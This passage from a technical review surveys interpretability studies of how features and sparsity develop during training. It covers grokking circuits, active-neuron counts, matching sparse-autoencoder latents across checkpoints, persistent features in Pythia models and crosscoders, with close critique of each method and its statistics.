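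The network's computation is sparse in terms of frequencies. A Fourier transform rewrites the scores as a sum of waves, and the waves at the five key frequencies explained 95% of the variance. Removing any one of the five raised the loss (the prediction error) significantly, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. The same computation is not sparse in terms of neurons. Of the 512 neurons, 433 mostly followed a wave of a single frequency, so dozens of neurons shared each frequency.

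Nanda and colleagues turned these ablations into two measures that they could apply to earlier checkpoints. Restricted loss is the loss when the scores keep only their constant term and the waves in $a+b$ at the key frequencies. It falls once the circuit that implements the algorithm starts to work, even if other parts of the network still interfere. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after the key frequencies are removed. They expected memorised answers to be spread over many frequencies, so that removing five would do little harm. Excluded loss should therefore stay low while the network relies on memorised answers and rise when it starts relying on the circuit.

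Along with these they tracked the test loss and the Gini coefficient of the frequencies in the weights. Training fell into three phases.

| Measure | Memorisation (epochs 0 to 1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400 to 9,400) | Cleanup (9,400 to 14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test loss | High | High | Drops suddenly |
| Restricted loss | High | Begins to fall | Keeps falling |
| Excluded loss | Falls | Rises | Levels off |
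| Gini coefficient | Roughly flat | Rises slowly | Rises sharply |

In the middle phase, the network's accuracy barely changed, but excluded loss shows that its answers on the training pairs depended more and more on the five frequencies. The circuit formed well before test accuracy jumped. The jump came when weight decay removed the memorised solution, which by then added to the size of the weights but no longer helped much with the training pairs.

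So the circuit is a learned structure and the memorised solution is a transient one. Sparsity helped to tell them apart because the circuit occupied just five frequencies, so an ablation could remove it and leave most of the memorised solution in place. The Gini coefficient alone would have been less useful, because its sharp rise marks when memorisation was removed, thousands of epochs after the circuit began to form.

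The method also depends on hindsight. Barez and colleagues note that researchers typically derive such progress measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. The five frequencies came from the final network, and the memorised solution was defined as whatever still worked without them. Nanda and colleagues also computed excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies in turn and took the highest, which requires no list of key frequencies, and the curves were broadly similar. But an analyst would still have to know that frequencies are the right components to look at.

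The choice of components affects which structure appears sparse. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained toy networks to compress inputs with 10,000 possible features into two numbers and reconstruct them. When the training set was small, the feature directions looked scattered, but the compressed training examples lay at the corners of a regular polygon. The networks had memorised the examples, and a plot of the features alone would not have shown this order. An analyst who measures early checkpoints with components taken from the final one is likely to mistake transient structure for noise for the same reason.

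In four repeat runs with other random seeds, the network learned the same algorithm, with three or four key frequencies that differed from run to run. Memorisation ended around epoch 1,400 in every run, but the later phases came at different times. The same phases therefore seem to recur on this task, though not at the same exact epochs. Nanda and colleagues also say that the analysis took a great deal of manual work and that their measures apply only to small networks on one particular task.

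### Active neurons in language models

Researchers have no comparable description of a whole language model, so studies of sparsity during training mostly count active neurons. The count depends heavily on the activation function, a fixed formula that determines a neuron's output. ReLU turns every negative input into 0. Many recent models instead use SiLU, a smoother function that turns negative inputs into small negative outputs, so hardly any neuron outputs exactly 0.

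In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 30 billion tokens. Each layer has 5,632 neurons. In some versions they added an L1 penalty, which raises the training loss in proportion to the average size of the activations.

| Activation function | L1 penalty | Neurons active per token, average over layers | Average accuracy on seven tests |
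|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU | None | 5,632 | 47.1% |
| ReLU | None | 911 | 46.4% |
| ReLU | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 29 | 46.2% |

L0 differs by a factor of almost 200 between models that perform about equally well. Earlier, *ReLU Strikes Back* (2023) also found that changing only the activation function changed sparsity but left performance similar.

Cetin and colleagues also tracked L0 during training. At every penalty strength they tried, it settled at a low level after only about 1,000 of the 30,000 steps, or roughly a billion tokens. With the penalty in the table, more than 30% of neurons were already dead by then, meaning they never activated during a step of about a million tokens. According to van der Wal and colleagues, small Pythia models only begin to give non-random answers after about two billion tokens, so a model probably learns most of what it knows after L0 settles.

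Whether the curve rises or falls can also depend on the training schedule. When Cetin and colleagues trained without a penalty for 5,000 steps and then phased in a much larger one over the next 5,000, almost no neurons died, but the number of active neurons rose considerably during training and ended at 108.

Luo, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Sparsing Law*, found opposite trends in models that differed only in their activation function. They trained models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters and measured the share of active neurons at successive checkpoints. For an amount of training data $D$, the curves that fitted were

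$$A_{\mathrm{ReLU}}(D) = \exp(-cD^{\alpha}+b) + A_0, \qquad A_{\mathrm{SiLU}}(D) = -\frac{c}{D^{\alpha}} + A_0$$

with constants fitted separately for each model. Both approach a limit $A_0$, but the ReLU curve falls towards it and the SiLU curve rises. More training made the ReLU models sparser and the SiLU models denser, although the two kinds scored about equally well on benchmarks. A larger ReLU model, with 2.4 billion parameters and almost 800 billion training tokens, followed the same falling curve towards a sparsity of 93.52%.

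The gradual decline in Luo and colleagues' ReLU models does not quite match the early settling that Cetin and colleagues report. The L1 penalty and the counting method may each explain some of the difference. Luo and colleagues ignore neurons whose contribution falls below a cut-off, chosen so that leaving out all of these neurons raises perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 1%. In one ReLU model, this method gave a share of active neurons 61% lower than a count of all non-zero activations.

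The result also depends on where in the layer the researcher measures sparsity. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) estimates critical sparsity, roughly the share of activations that a model can do without. In Gemma3-1B, a small model from Google, further training to follow instructions raised critical sparsity at the MLP's input from 28.5% to 32.1% but left it almost unchanged in the MLP's inner layer, at 50.2% before and 50.0% after.

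The number of active latents (L0), unlike the number of active neurons, depends on the choice of SAE as well as on the network. Heap and colleagues fixed L0 at 32 latents per token for both trained and random networks, so it could not reveal a difference in sparsity between them. Even when L0 is free to vary, it depends on how the dictionary is fitted. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) decomposes the matrix that converts Pythia-160M's last activation into a score for each token. SAEs trained separately on 32 checkpoints needed a far higher L0 than one dictionary shared by all the checkpoints.

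### Other causes of rising sparsity

Measured sparsity can increase because the text has changed. Luo and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models were sparser on formatted material such as code and multiple-choice questions. In Cetin and colleagues' model, fragments of web links activated the fewest neurons, and informative words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" were among the words that activated the most. If a developer adds more code halfway through training and measures sparsity on the training batches, the curve may rise even if the network has not changed. Only a fixed test set allows a fair comparison between checkpoints. *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima* (2026) reports sparsity on training batches separately from sparsity on a test set.

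Dying neurons also lower L0. If 1,000 neurons each fire on 10% of tokens, the average L0 is 100. If 300 of them die and the others don't change, the average falls to 70, although no surviving neuron has become more selective. Checking how often each neuron fires would reveal the cause of the drop.

Weight decay can make a network sparser by removing parts it no longer uses, as it did in the cleanup phase, but the algorithm doesn't require that sparsity. Nanda and colleagues trained some networks with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, instead of weight decay. With half the neurons off at a time, three networks reached more than 99.95% test accuracy, and waves at their key frequencies still explained 86% to 89% of the variance in the scores. But the Gini coefficients of their input weights were 0.20 to 0.26, compared with 0.55 to 0.80 for networks trained with weight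 decay. An analyst who relied on the Gini coefficient would probably have concluded that the dropout networks had never formed the circuit.

Encouraging sparsity directly with an L1 penalty on the weights did not help either, and the networks never learned to generalise. Nanda and colleagues suspect that the penalty concentrated the computation in a few neurons, whereas the algorithm requires many neurons to share a few frequencies.

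One sparse component seemed to do nothing, even in the network the researchers understood best. The weights that encode the input numbers had six strong frequencies, but later parts of the network appeared to use only five. The sixth stood out from the background as clearly as a learned feature would, yet the loss did not rise when the researchers removed frequencies other than the key five from the scores. The network may have used the sixth frequency earlier in training, or it may never have used it. Ablating that frequency at earlier checkpoints would help to decide which.

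## Matching features found separately at each checkpoint

To find out which features changed between two checkpoints, an analyst can train a separate SAE on each and match their latents. A latent found at both checkpoints has presumably survived, while one found only at the earlier checkpoint has presumably disappeared and one found only at the later checkpoint is presumably new. But each SAE orders its latents arbitrarily and may divide up the activations differently, so the result depends heavily on how the analyst decides that two latents are the same.

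### From two dictionaries to births and deaths

The analyst first runs the same text through both checkpoints and their SAEs. Each latent then has a decoder vector, which gives its direction, and an activation profile, which lists its activation on every token. One way to score a pair of latents is by the cosine between their decoder vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The other common score is the correlation between their activation profiles,

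$$r(u,v) = \frac{\sum_s (a_u(s)-\bar a_u)(a_v(s)-\bar a_v)}{\|a_u-\bar a_u\|\,\|a_v-\bar a_v\|}$$

where $a_u(s)$ is the activation of the earlier latent $u$ on token $s$, $\bar a_u$ is its average, and $v$ is a latent at the later checkpoint.

Cosine similarity takes less compute than correlation because it needs no text. But it fails if a feature's direction changes during training while the feature keeps responding to the same words. Correlation still works in that case, though it needs enough tokens on which the latents are active, and it can't separate two features that always occur together.

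The analyst then has to turn the table of scores into pairs. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) lists several ways to do this. Some researchers match each latent to its nearest counterpart by cosine similarity. Others use linear assignment, which looks for the best set of one-to-one pairs, or optimal transport, which can divide one latent's match among several partners. Crosscoders avoid this matching step by sharing one dictionary across checkpoints.

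The choice matters when two latents have the same best match. Suppose the earlier SAE has latents A1 and A2, the later one has B1 and B2, and the correlations are as follows.

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.20 |

The analyst accepts a pair only if its correlation is at least 0.5. Greedy matching takes the pair with the highest correlation first, so it matches A1 with B1. That leaves A2 and B2, whose correlation of 0.20 is below the cut-off. The analyst therefore records A1 and B1 as one stable feature, and also records the death of A2 and the birth of B2.

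The Hungarian algorithm, the standard method for linear assignment, maximises the total over all pairs. Matching A1 with B1 and A2 with B2 gives 0.90 + 0.20 = 1.10, while matching A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives 0.80 + 0.85 = 1.65. The algorithm therefore chooses the second assignment, in which both pairs pass the cut-off. By this matching, two features survived and none were born or died, although the network and both SAEs are the same as before.

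The Hungarian result isn't necessarily correct. Two latents that correlate with B1 at 0.90 and 0.85 must correlate with each other at more than 0.5, so A1 and A2 would count as the same feature under the cut-off. The later SAE may have merged most of what they had in common into B1 and represented the rest of A1 with B2, but a one-to-one assignment can't capture a merger or a split.

Such conflicts may be rare in practice. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) matched each latent to its nearest neighbour by cosine, allowing several latents to share a partner, then repeated the analysis with the Hungarian algorithm. The two methods selected almost the same set of matched latents (an overlap of 0.978 on a scale from 0 to 1). However, the SAEs were trained on similar activations, and checkpoints far apart in training could produce more conflicts.

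The cut-off probably deserves more attention than the algorithm. Two profiles with a correlation of 0.5 share only a quarter of their variance. Errors can also build up along a chain of matches. If a latent correlates at 0.7 with its match at the next checkpoint, and that match correlates at 0.7 with a latent at the following checkpoint, the first and third latents may be uncorrelated. An analyst who reports a long-lived feature should therefore compare its first and last profiles directly.

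A good matching score doesn't guarantee that two latents do the same thing in the network. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting both how many matched pairs have a high decoder cosine and how many pass a test of their effects on the output.

### Starting each SAE from the last one

*Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduces SAE-Track, a method that avoids the need for matching. It trains an SAE on the first checkpoint, then initialises the SAE for each later checkpoint with the weights of the previous one. Latent 500 in one SAE develops out of latent 500 in the SAE before it, so the analyst can follow a latent by its number.

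They justify this by showing that activations change little in one training step. If $\eta$ is the learning rate, $G$ limits the size of the gradient and $L$ limits how quickly activations change with the weights, then to a first approximation

$$\|x^{(t)}-x^{(t-1)}\| \le \eta L G$$

This limit applies to a single step. Xu and colleagues' main experiment, on a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, used every checkpoint up to about step 23,000 and every fifth one after that. Those later checkpoints are 5,000 steps apart, so the limit is 5,000 times looser, and the argument gives little reason to think that a latent keeps its identity between them.

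The method greatly reduces computation. The first SAE trained on 300 million tokens, the next four on 5 million each and the rest on 15 million each. For the 57 checkpoints in the schedule, that comes to about 1.1 billion tokens, compared with about 17 billion if every SAE had needed 300 million. It also removes one source of disagreement, the different random starting weights of separately trained SAEs.

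A drawback is that SAE-Track may create some of the continuity it finds. A latent that already reconstructs the activations fairly well is unlikely to change much, even if an SAE trained from scratch would have divided them differently. A latent stays in the dictionary after its feature disappears, and may come to represent something else. Early features could also occupy latents that would otherwise represent later features.

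To check for this, Xu and colleagues ran the procedure backwards, from the final checkpoint to the first, and found the same overall trends. But the backward run also passes weights from one SAE to the next, so it can't show how much of the continuity comes from doing that. In another check, the last SAE in the forward series had a reconstruction error and sparsity similar to those of an SAE trained from scratch on the final checkpoint, but two SAEs can have similar averages on these measures and still have different latents. Xu and colleagues describe SAE-Track as a tool for study that does not enforce strict tracking.

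### How features form and drift

With SAE-Track, Xu and colleagues distinguish token-level features, which are active mostly on one token such as "century", from concept-level features, which are active on related tokens. One concept-level feature responds to both "authentication" and "getRole()", code related to user accounts. Token-level features exist from the start of training, alongside latents whose activity looks like noise. Concept-level features form during a middle phase, and both kinds stabilise towards the end.

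The researchers followed 256 randomly chosen latents and sorted their histories into three patterns. Some kept responding to the same token, some shifted from one meaning to another, and some began as noise and later responded to a particular token or concept. People made these judgements by reading the passages where each latent was most active.

Changes can be subtler than the three patterns suggest. One latent was active on "firm" from the first checkpoint, whether the word meant a company or described a mattress. By the final checkpoint, the passages that activated it most strongly were about companies, such as law firms. Training had narrowed what the latent responds to, but an analyst comparing only the top token would call it unchanged.

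Xu and colleagues also measured formation without relying on anyone's reading. For each latent $i$, they took the 25 tokens, in their contexts, on which it was most active at the final checkpoint. They then went back to each earlier checkpoint $t$ and computed

$$M_i(t) = \overline{\mathrm{Sim}}(A_i^t) - \overline{\mathrm{Sim}}(A_{\mathrm{random}})$$

The first term is the average cosine similarity between the network's activations on those 25 tokens at checkpoint $t$, and the second is the same average for randomly chosen tokens. A high score means the network already represents the tokens similarly. Token-level features mostly scored high from the beginning, probably because each token has a fixed starting vector. Concept-level features started lower and rose gradually.

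This version of the measure uses the network's own activations, so the intermediate SAEs can't distort it. But the 25 tokens come from the final SAE, so the measure leaves out any feature that formed and later disappeared. A feature's score can also drop for reasons unrelated to the feature. Early in the training of a small GPT-2 model, the activations on all tokens became almost parallel. If random tokens have an average similarity of 0.98, no feature can score above 0.02, so every feature seems to vanish at once. Xu and colleagues found such severe collapse in only one of the models they tested.

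The SAE-Track study compared each latent's decoder vector during training with its final one and found that most changed direction considerably, including those of latents whose meaning had already settled. The method tends to favour continuity, so it is unlikely to have created this drift. An analyst who matches early and late checkpoints by decoder cosine similarity alone will probably record some features as dead when they are still there.

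### Persistent features in two Pythia models

In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) used separately trained SAEs to test whether long-lived features matter more. They studied Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M at seven checkpoints: steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000. They trained one SAE for each of four layers at each checkpoint, or 28 per model. Each SAE had 64 times as many latents as the activation had dimensions, with 32 latents active per token.

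They recorded each feature's activations on 20,000 tokens and used the Hungarian algorithm to match features between neighbouring checkpoints, accepting pairs with a correlation of at least 0.5. A matched feature counts as stable, an unmatched one at the later checkpoint as born, and an unmatched one at the earlier checkpoint as dead. They compared only features active on at least 100 tokens (0.5%), which excludes most features for single uncommon words.

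A feature counts as persistent if it was stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. Pythia-160M had 51 persistent features out of 2,408 active at the end of training, and Pythia-410M had 49 out of 4,114. One persistent feature in layer 8 of the smaller model is active on words that open a sentence and frame what follows, such as "Although" and "Despite".

Most of the persistent features (37 of the 51 and 29 of the 49) were present by step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training, when the smaller model still predicted text poorly. About a third were already weakly active at step 0, so training may have strengthened these rather than created them.

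Broad features were much more likely to last. Stecher and colleagues ranked the features at step 1,000 by how widely their activity spread over the tokens. In Pythia-160M, 43% of the top quarter survived to the end of training, compared with 0.6% of the bottom quarter. In Pythia-410M, the figures were 38% and 0.4%.

They then tried to predict at step 1,000 which features would persist, using six properties of each feature, such as how evenly its activity is spread. The predictor had an AUC of 0.80 for the smaller model and 0.83 for the larger. An AUC of 0.80 means that 80% of the time, the predictor ranks a randomly chosen feature that persists above a randomly chosen one that doesn't.

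Finally, they removed whole groups of features from all four layers at once. They first replaced the activations with the SAEs' reconstructions, which itself reduces accuracy somewhat, and then measured how much further the loss rose when they removed each group. They compared the persistent features with two other groups of about the same size, chosen by rank. One feature contains another if the second is active mostly on tokens where the first is active too, and a feature that contains many others ranks high. One comparison group had the same rank as the persistent features but had not lasted as long. The other consisted of low-ranking features that contained no others. Such features are typically narrower.

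| Group removed | Pythia-160M, rise in loss (95% interval) | Pythia-410M, rise in loss (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent features | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Non-persistent features of equal rank | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Narrow features | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

A rise of 0.90 nats means the probability the model gives to the correct next token falls, on a geometric average, by a factor of about 2.5. Removing features one at a time showed no such difference between ranks. Stecher and colleagues conclude that the persistent features form a "scaffold" that much of the model's performance depends on and around which later features develop. By the end of training, 64% of active features in Pythia-160M and 53% in Pythia-410M were linked to this scaffold through overlapping activity. Overlap alone can't show that the early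 features caused the later ones to form.

### How well the scaffold holds up

The ablation results are much stronger for the larger model. At 160M, the intervals for persistent and non-persistent features overlap from 0.51 to 0.90. There could still be a real difference, especially if both measurements used the same text, but establishing one would require an interval for the difference itself. At 410M, the intervals are far apart, and ablating persistent features has almost four times the effect of ablating non-persistent features of equal rank.

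The paper's most striking number, that persistent features carry about 91 times the load of narrow ones, comes from dividing 0.90 by 0.01 and ignoring the minus sign. The interval for the narrow features includes zero, so the ratio could be almost anything. At 410M, the same ratio is 0.52 to 0.24, or about 2.2. Removing the narrow features there also does more damage than removing non-persistent features of equal rank, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a high rank makes a feature important.

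A breakdown of the 51 persistent features in Pythia-160M weakens the case further. A language model had labelled the features and rated its confidence in each label. Removing the 19 with low-confidence labels together raised the loss by 0.91 nats. Many of these respond to broken characters or fragments of Chinese, Japanese and Korean text. Removing the other 32, including the feature for "Although" and "Despite", raised it by 0.001 nats, with an interval from −0.31 to 0.17. So most of the persistent features had no detectable joint effect. Almost none of the total effect remains without the 19, although Stecher and colleagues suggest that the scaffold result still holds. The interval for the 19 runs from 0.06 to 2.55, and quite possibly a few unusual passages account for much of the increase.

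The paper also describes the ablation inconsistently, in one place as setting features to zero and in another as replacing them with their average. The two can give different results for a feature that is active on many tokens, because setting it to zero also removes its average contribution, which the later layers may depend on. An appendix also gives the total for all 51 features as 1.00 nats instead of 0.90.

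The prediction result is less useful than the AUC suggests, because persistent features are rare. At step 1,000, Pythia-160M had 3,198 active features, of which 37 would persist. Of the 37 features the predictor ranked highest, only 4 persisted, a precision of 10.8%, which is about nine times better than chance. The top 370 contained about 17 of the persistent features. The paper also reports an AUC of 0.76 for layer 11 of this model, but that layer had no persistent features, and an AUC can't be calculated without any.

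Some of the evidence for early formation follows from the definition of stability. A feature that first appeared after step 40,000 can't be stable at four of the six checkpoints. When Stecher and colleagues required stability at all six, 37 features remained, and every one had been present by step 1,000. The requirement guarantees this, since a feature must be present at the first checkpoint to be stable at all six, but they take it as a sign that the finding is robust.

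The same caution applies to the claim that features arise and die about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training. If poor matching produces the same number of false births in every comparison, the apparent birth rate per step will fall as the checkpoints get further apart. The first comparison covers 1,000 steps, the second 9,000 and the third 30,000, so the rate from false births alone would be one-ninth of its initial value in the second comparison and one-thirtieth in the third.

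Short SAE training runs make false births more likely. Each SAE trained on 256,000 activations (4,000 steps of 64), although an appendix gives 128,000. Xu and colleagues used more than a thousand times as many for their first SAE. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), the share of latents that matched between two SAEs rose with training but was still only 0.198 after about 200 million activations. That test required a decoder cosine above 0.9, so its figures aren't directly comparable, but a match rate clearly depends on the SAE's training as well as on the network. Broad features are active on more tokens, so they give a briefly trained SAE more to learn from, which may partly explain why they survive better.

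Stecher and colleagues repeated the analysis from three more initialisations for Pythia-160M and two more for Pythia-410M, and also with SAEs trained for longer on more data. The number of persistent features varied by at most 12% across seeds, and at least 70% of them came from broad early features each time. The gap in load between persistent and non-persistent features reappeared in every repeat at 410M, but the paper does not claim this for 160M, where the intervals overlap. The persistent group is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one run, but its importance in the smaller model remains uncertain.

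### Stable activity with a changing direction

Stecher and colleagues report that the persistent features' activation profiles were already close to their final form at step 1,000, while their decoder directions were almost unrelated to their final ones. This agrees with the drift that Xu and colleagues observed. But the result is partly guaranteed by how Stecher's team selected persistent features, since they matched them by activation and placed no condition on direction.

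To test whether direction matters, they gave each persistent feature in the final SAE its decoder vector from step 1,000 and changed nothing else. The loss rose by 0.96 nats at 160M and 0.61 at 410M, slightly more than when they removed the features, so the old directions evidently don't help the final network. The test doesn't distinguish a change in the features from a rotation of the whole representation, which would make every old direction wrong.

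Matching can go badly wrong when the representation changes, as it did in layer 11 of Pythia-160M. Between steps 80,000 and 120,000, the number of active features there fell from 612 to 39, while the model's loss continued to improve. The researchers looked at the activations without an SAE and found that they had collapsed onto far fewer directions, with an effective dimension of 84 at step 80,000 and 13 at the end. But the final SAE reconstructed the layer so poorly that using it was worse than replacing the layer's activations with their average, so one can't conclude from its few surviving latents that the network had lost hundreds of features.

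In this layer, at least, a short training run did not cause the missing latents. With ten times as much data, the SAE had 38 active features instead of 37, and its reconstruction was roughly as good as the average.

### Topic features in Pythia-12B

Researchers can also train a single SAE on the final checkpoint and apply it to earlier ones. In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) did this with 25 checkpoints of Pythia-12B and about 26,000 questions from MMLU and a harder version of it. Their SAE had 512 latents and kept only the strongest one for each question. They selected latents whose descriptions were reliable and matched school subjects, such as one for applications of Newton's laws, and counted how many were active at each checkpoint.

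Fewer than 3% were active during the first 1,000 steps, and more than 99% at the end. The share fell by 31.8 percentage points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, then rose by 55.9 points over the next 10,000 steps. Sawmya and colleagues suggest that the network may have reorganised its features during the dip, or that training may have become less effective for a time.

The method itself could also produce such a dip. If a feature's direction drifts, the final SAE may miss it at an earlier checkpoint even though the network has it. Since only one latent can be active per question, a shift in the activations that favours a few latents would keep the others from activating. The approach also doesn't help find transient structure, because the dictionary comes from the final checkpoint.

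Sawmya and colleagues applied the same dictionary to smaller Pythia models, after a Procrustes rotation to align their activations with the largest model's. The share of topic latents that were active rose from under 5% at 160 million parameters to about 95% at 410 million. They suggest that smaller models lack the capacity for these concepts. But one measure of how well the rotated activations fit also began to rise sharply at 410 million parameters, so better alignment may explain part of the increase.

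They also compared layers and found that latents from the first layers were active near the input, mostly inactive in the middle and partly active again in the last layer. The first and last layers may both represent individual tokens, since the model receives tokens at the input and predicts them at the output.

### Comparing populations in a bilingual model

Some questions can be answered without matching individual latents across checkpoints. In *How LLMs Learn*, Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025) studied a Japanese and English model with 1.8 billion parameters at six checkpoints, from step 10 to step 988,240. They trained a separate SAE with 32,768 latents on each checkpoint and compared the shares of different kinds of latent. They counted a latent as English if at least 90% of the texts that activated it most were in English, as Japanese if at least 90% were in Japanese, and as mixed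 otherwise.

At first, most latents were mixed because they were active on seemingly random tokens. By the middle of training, more were specific to one language, such as one for the English word "known" and another for the Japanese word for equipment. The mixed share later rose again, but these latents often responded to the same meaning in both languages, such as one that was active where a text defined a term. Inaba and colleagues conclude that the model learned each language separately before connecting them.

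The mixed share includes both noise and shared meaning, so it couldn't have supported this conclusion alone. The researchers also had to read examples, and they classified the first 100 latents at each checkpoint by hand. With 100 latents, a share near one half is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, in addition to any disagreement about the labels. Comparing shares avoids false matches, but it doesn't show whether an English latent came to respond to Japanese as well or was replaced by a new bilingual latent.

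### Features that move between layers

The studies of language models described here match features within a layer, so a feature that moved to another layer would seem to disappear from the first and newly form in the second. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) looked for such moves in a small 12-layer image classifier that they trained for 300 epochs. They used only the activations of the special token from which the model makes its final classification.

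Järve and colleagues computed two scores for each feature at every other layer and checkpoint. The first applies the feature's own SAE there and checks whether the same images activate the feature. The second finds the most similar latent in an SAE trained separately on that layer and checkpoint. The first can miss a feature that has changed direction, and the second can miss one that the separately trained SAE failed to find. The researchers keep the higher score, so a feature seems to disappear only if both methods miss it.

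Features moved mainly towards earlier layers, and mostly early in training. The average shift reached about 2.5 layers in the regions with the strongest movement. Movement towards deeper layers was rare and never involved more than 4% of features. Features in the deeper layers also settled in place sooner. Raghu and colleagues found an apparently opposite, bottom-up order with SVCCA, but they measured each layer's activations as a whole, which may be close to their final form while individual features are still becoming easier or harder to detect there.

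Keeping the higher score makes it less likely that a surviving feature is counted as dead, but more likely that unrelated features are matched, particularly since the second score is the best of up to 960 candidates. The researchers also count a feature as present wherever its similarity exceeds half of its best score elsewhere. A feature whose best match is only 0.2 therefore counts as present at 0.11, and the map of its movements may consist largely of chance resemblances. Järve and colleagues studied one small architecture and say that stronger claims would require SAEs trained from several seeds.

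## Training one dictionary on many checkpoints

A crosscoder learns one dictionary from several checkpoints together, so there are no separate SAEs to match. Latent 500, for example, is the same latent at every checkpoint, and the analyst only has to follow how its output vector changes. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced crosscoders mainly to follow features through the layers of one model and to compare different models. Two later studies trained them on checkpoints to find out when features form and when they start to affect the model's output.

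### How a crosscoder works

The analyst runs each token $x$ through every chosen checkpoint $c$ and collects its activation $h_c(x)$ from the same layer. Each checkpoint has its own encoder, a matrix $E_c$. The crosscoder multiplies each activation by the encoder for its checkpoint and adds up the results:

$$f(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_c E_c\,h_c(x) + b\Big)$$

The function $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero. What remains is one sparse list for all the checkpoints, with an activation $f_i(x)$ for each latent $i$. Each checkpoint also has its own decoder, which gives latent $i$ the vector $d_{i,c}$ and rebuilds that checkpoint's activation:

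$$\hat h_c(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_{i,c} + b_c$$

Here $b$ and $b_c$ are adjustable constants. In this basic version, a latent is active on the same tokens at every checkpoint, but its vector can point in a different direction at each. A crosscoder therefore identifies a feature by the tokens that activate it. This suits the study of training, because Xu et al. and Stecher et al. both found that a feature's direction can change a lot while the feature keeps responding to the same text.

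Training the crosscoder minimises a loss with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_c \|h_c(x)-\hat h_c(x)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_c\sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_{i,c}\|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, summed over the checkpoints. The second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by $\lambda$. The penalty multiplies each latent's activation by its decoder norm, the length of $d_{i,c}$. If it counted activations alone, the crosscoder could halve the penalty by halving every activation and doubling every decoder vector, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged and make the activations no sparser. For example, an activation of 4 with a decoder norm of 1 adds as much to the reconstruction as an activation of 2 with a norm of 2.

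The choice to sum the norms also matters. Lindsey and colleagues considered using the square root of the sum of their squares instead, which gives a better trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity across all the activations together. Suppose a latent has a norm of 1 at one checkpoint and 0 at another. Raising the zero to 0.1 adds 0.1 to the plain sum but only about 0.005 to the square root. The square root would therefore barely penalise small stray norms, making it harder to see which features belong to a single checkpoint.

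### What the decoder norm measures

Suppose a latent has an activation of 2 whenever the word "black" occurs, and the first checkpoint has no such feature. At that checkpoint, a decoder vector of length 0.5 would add a stray vector of length 1 to the reconstruction for "black". If the reconstruction was otherwise perfect, this would add 1 to the squared error and $\lambda$ to the penalty. Shrinking the decoder vector to zero would remove both increases. At a checkpoint that does have the feature, shrinking the vector would make the reconstruction worse. Training therefore tends to produce long decoder vectors where a feature is strong and short ones where it is absent. *ChronoLens* (2026) warns that training can also suppress a direction that a checkpoint really has.

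For two checkpoints, the relative decoder norm puts this on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\mathrm{RelDec}_i = \frac{\|d_{i,2}\|}{\|d_{i,1}\|+\|d_{i,2}\|}$$

A value near 0 means that the feature is mostly present at the first checkpoint, near 1 mostly at the second, and near 0.5 about equally at both. Lindsey and colleagues compared Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet before and after fine-tuning and found three clear groups of latents: those specific to the earlier version, those specific to the fine-tuned one, and those shared by both. Almost all the shared latents had decoder vectors that pointed the same way in both models. For a few thousand, the match was poor or negative, so equal norms don't guarantee that a feature has the same function in both models.

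In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested how well decoder norm tracks a feature's presence, using a 6,144-latent crosscoder trained on checkpoints of Pythia-160M. For each latent and checkpoint, they trained a linear classifier (a probe) to predict from that checkpoint's activations alone whether the latent was active. The probe should make few errors if the checkpoint represents the feature strongly. The correlation between probe error and decoder norm averaged −0.867 across latents (standard deviation 0.153).

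This is good but incomplete support for reading the norm as a measure of presence. The correlation of −0.867 accounts for about three quarters of the variation, and the fit was clearly worse for some latents. The labels also came from the crosscoder itself, so the probes show that the information is easier to read where the norm is high, but not that the network uses it.

Only the shape of a decoder-norm curve is meaningful. *Learning to Read Out* points out that multiplying a latent's activations by any positive number and dividing all its decoder vectors by the same number changes no reconstruction. For example, an activation of 10 with decoder norms of 0.2 and 0.4 at two checkpoints is equivalent to an activation of 5 with norms of 0.4 and 0.8. The feature doubles in strength in both cases, but comparing the heights of different latents' curves would mean little.

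Researchers also usually rescale the activations before training the crosscoder, so that every checkpoint counts about equally. Ge and colleagues gave all checkpoints the same average activation length. The norm then measures a feature's share of the activation. If a feature keeps contributing a vector of length 2 while the average activation grows from 10 to 40, its norm falls to a quarter of its earlier value. They saw this effect in a small GPT-2 model trained at Stanford. Early in training, the vectors that mark each token's position were so long that features already present at the start had low norms and seemed to peak later.

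### Initialisation features and emergent features in Pythia

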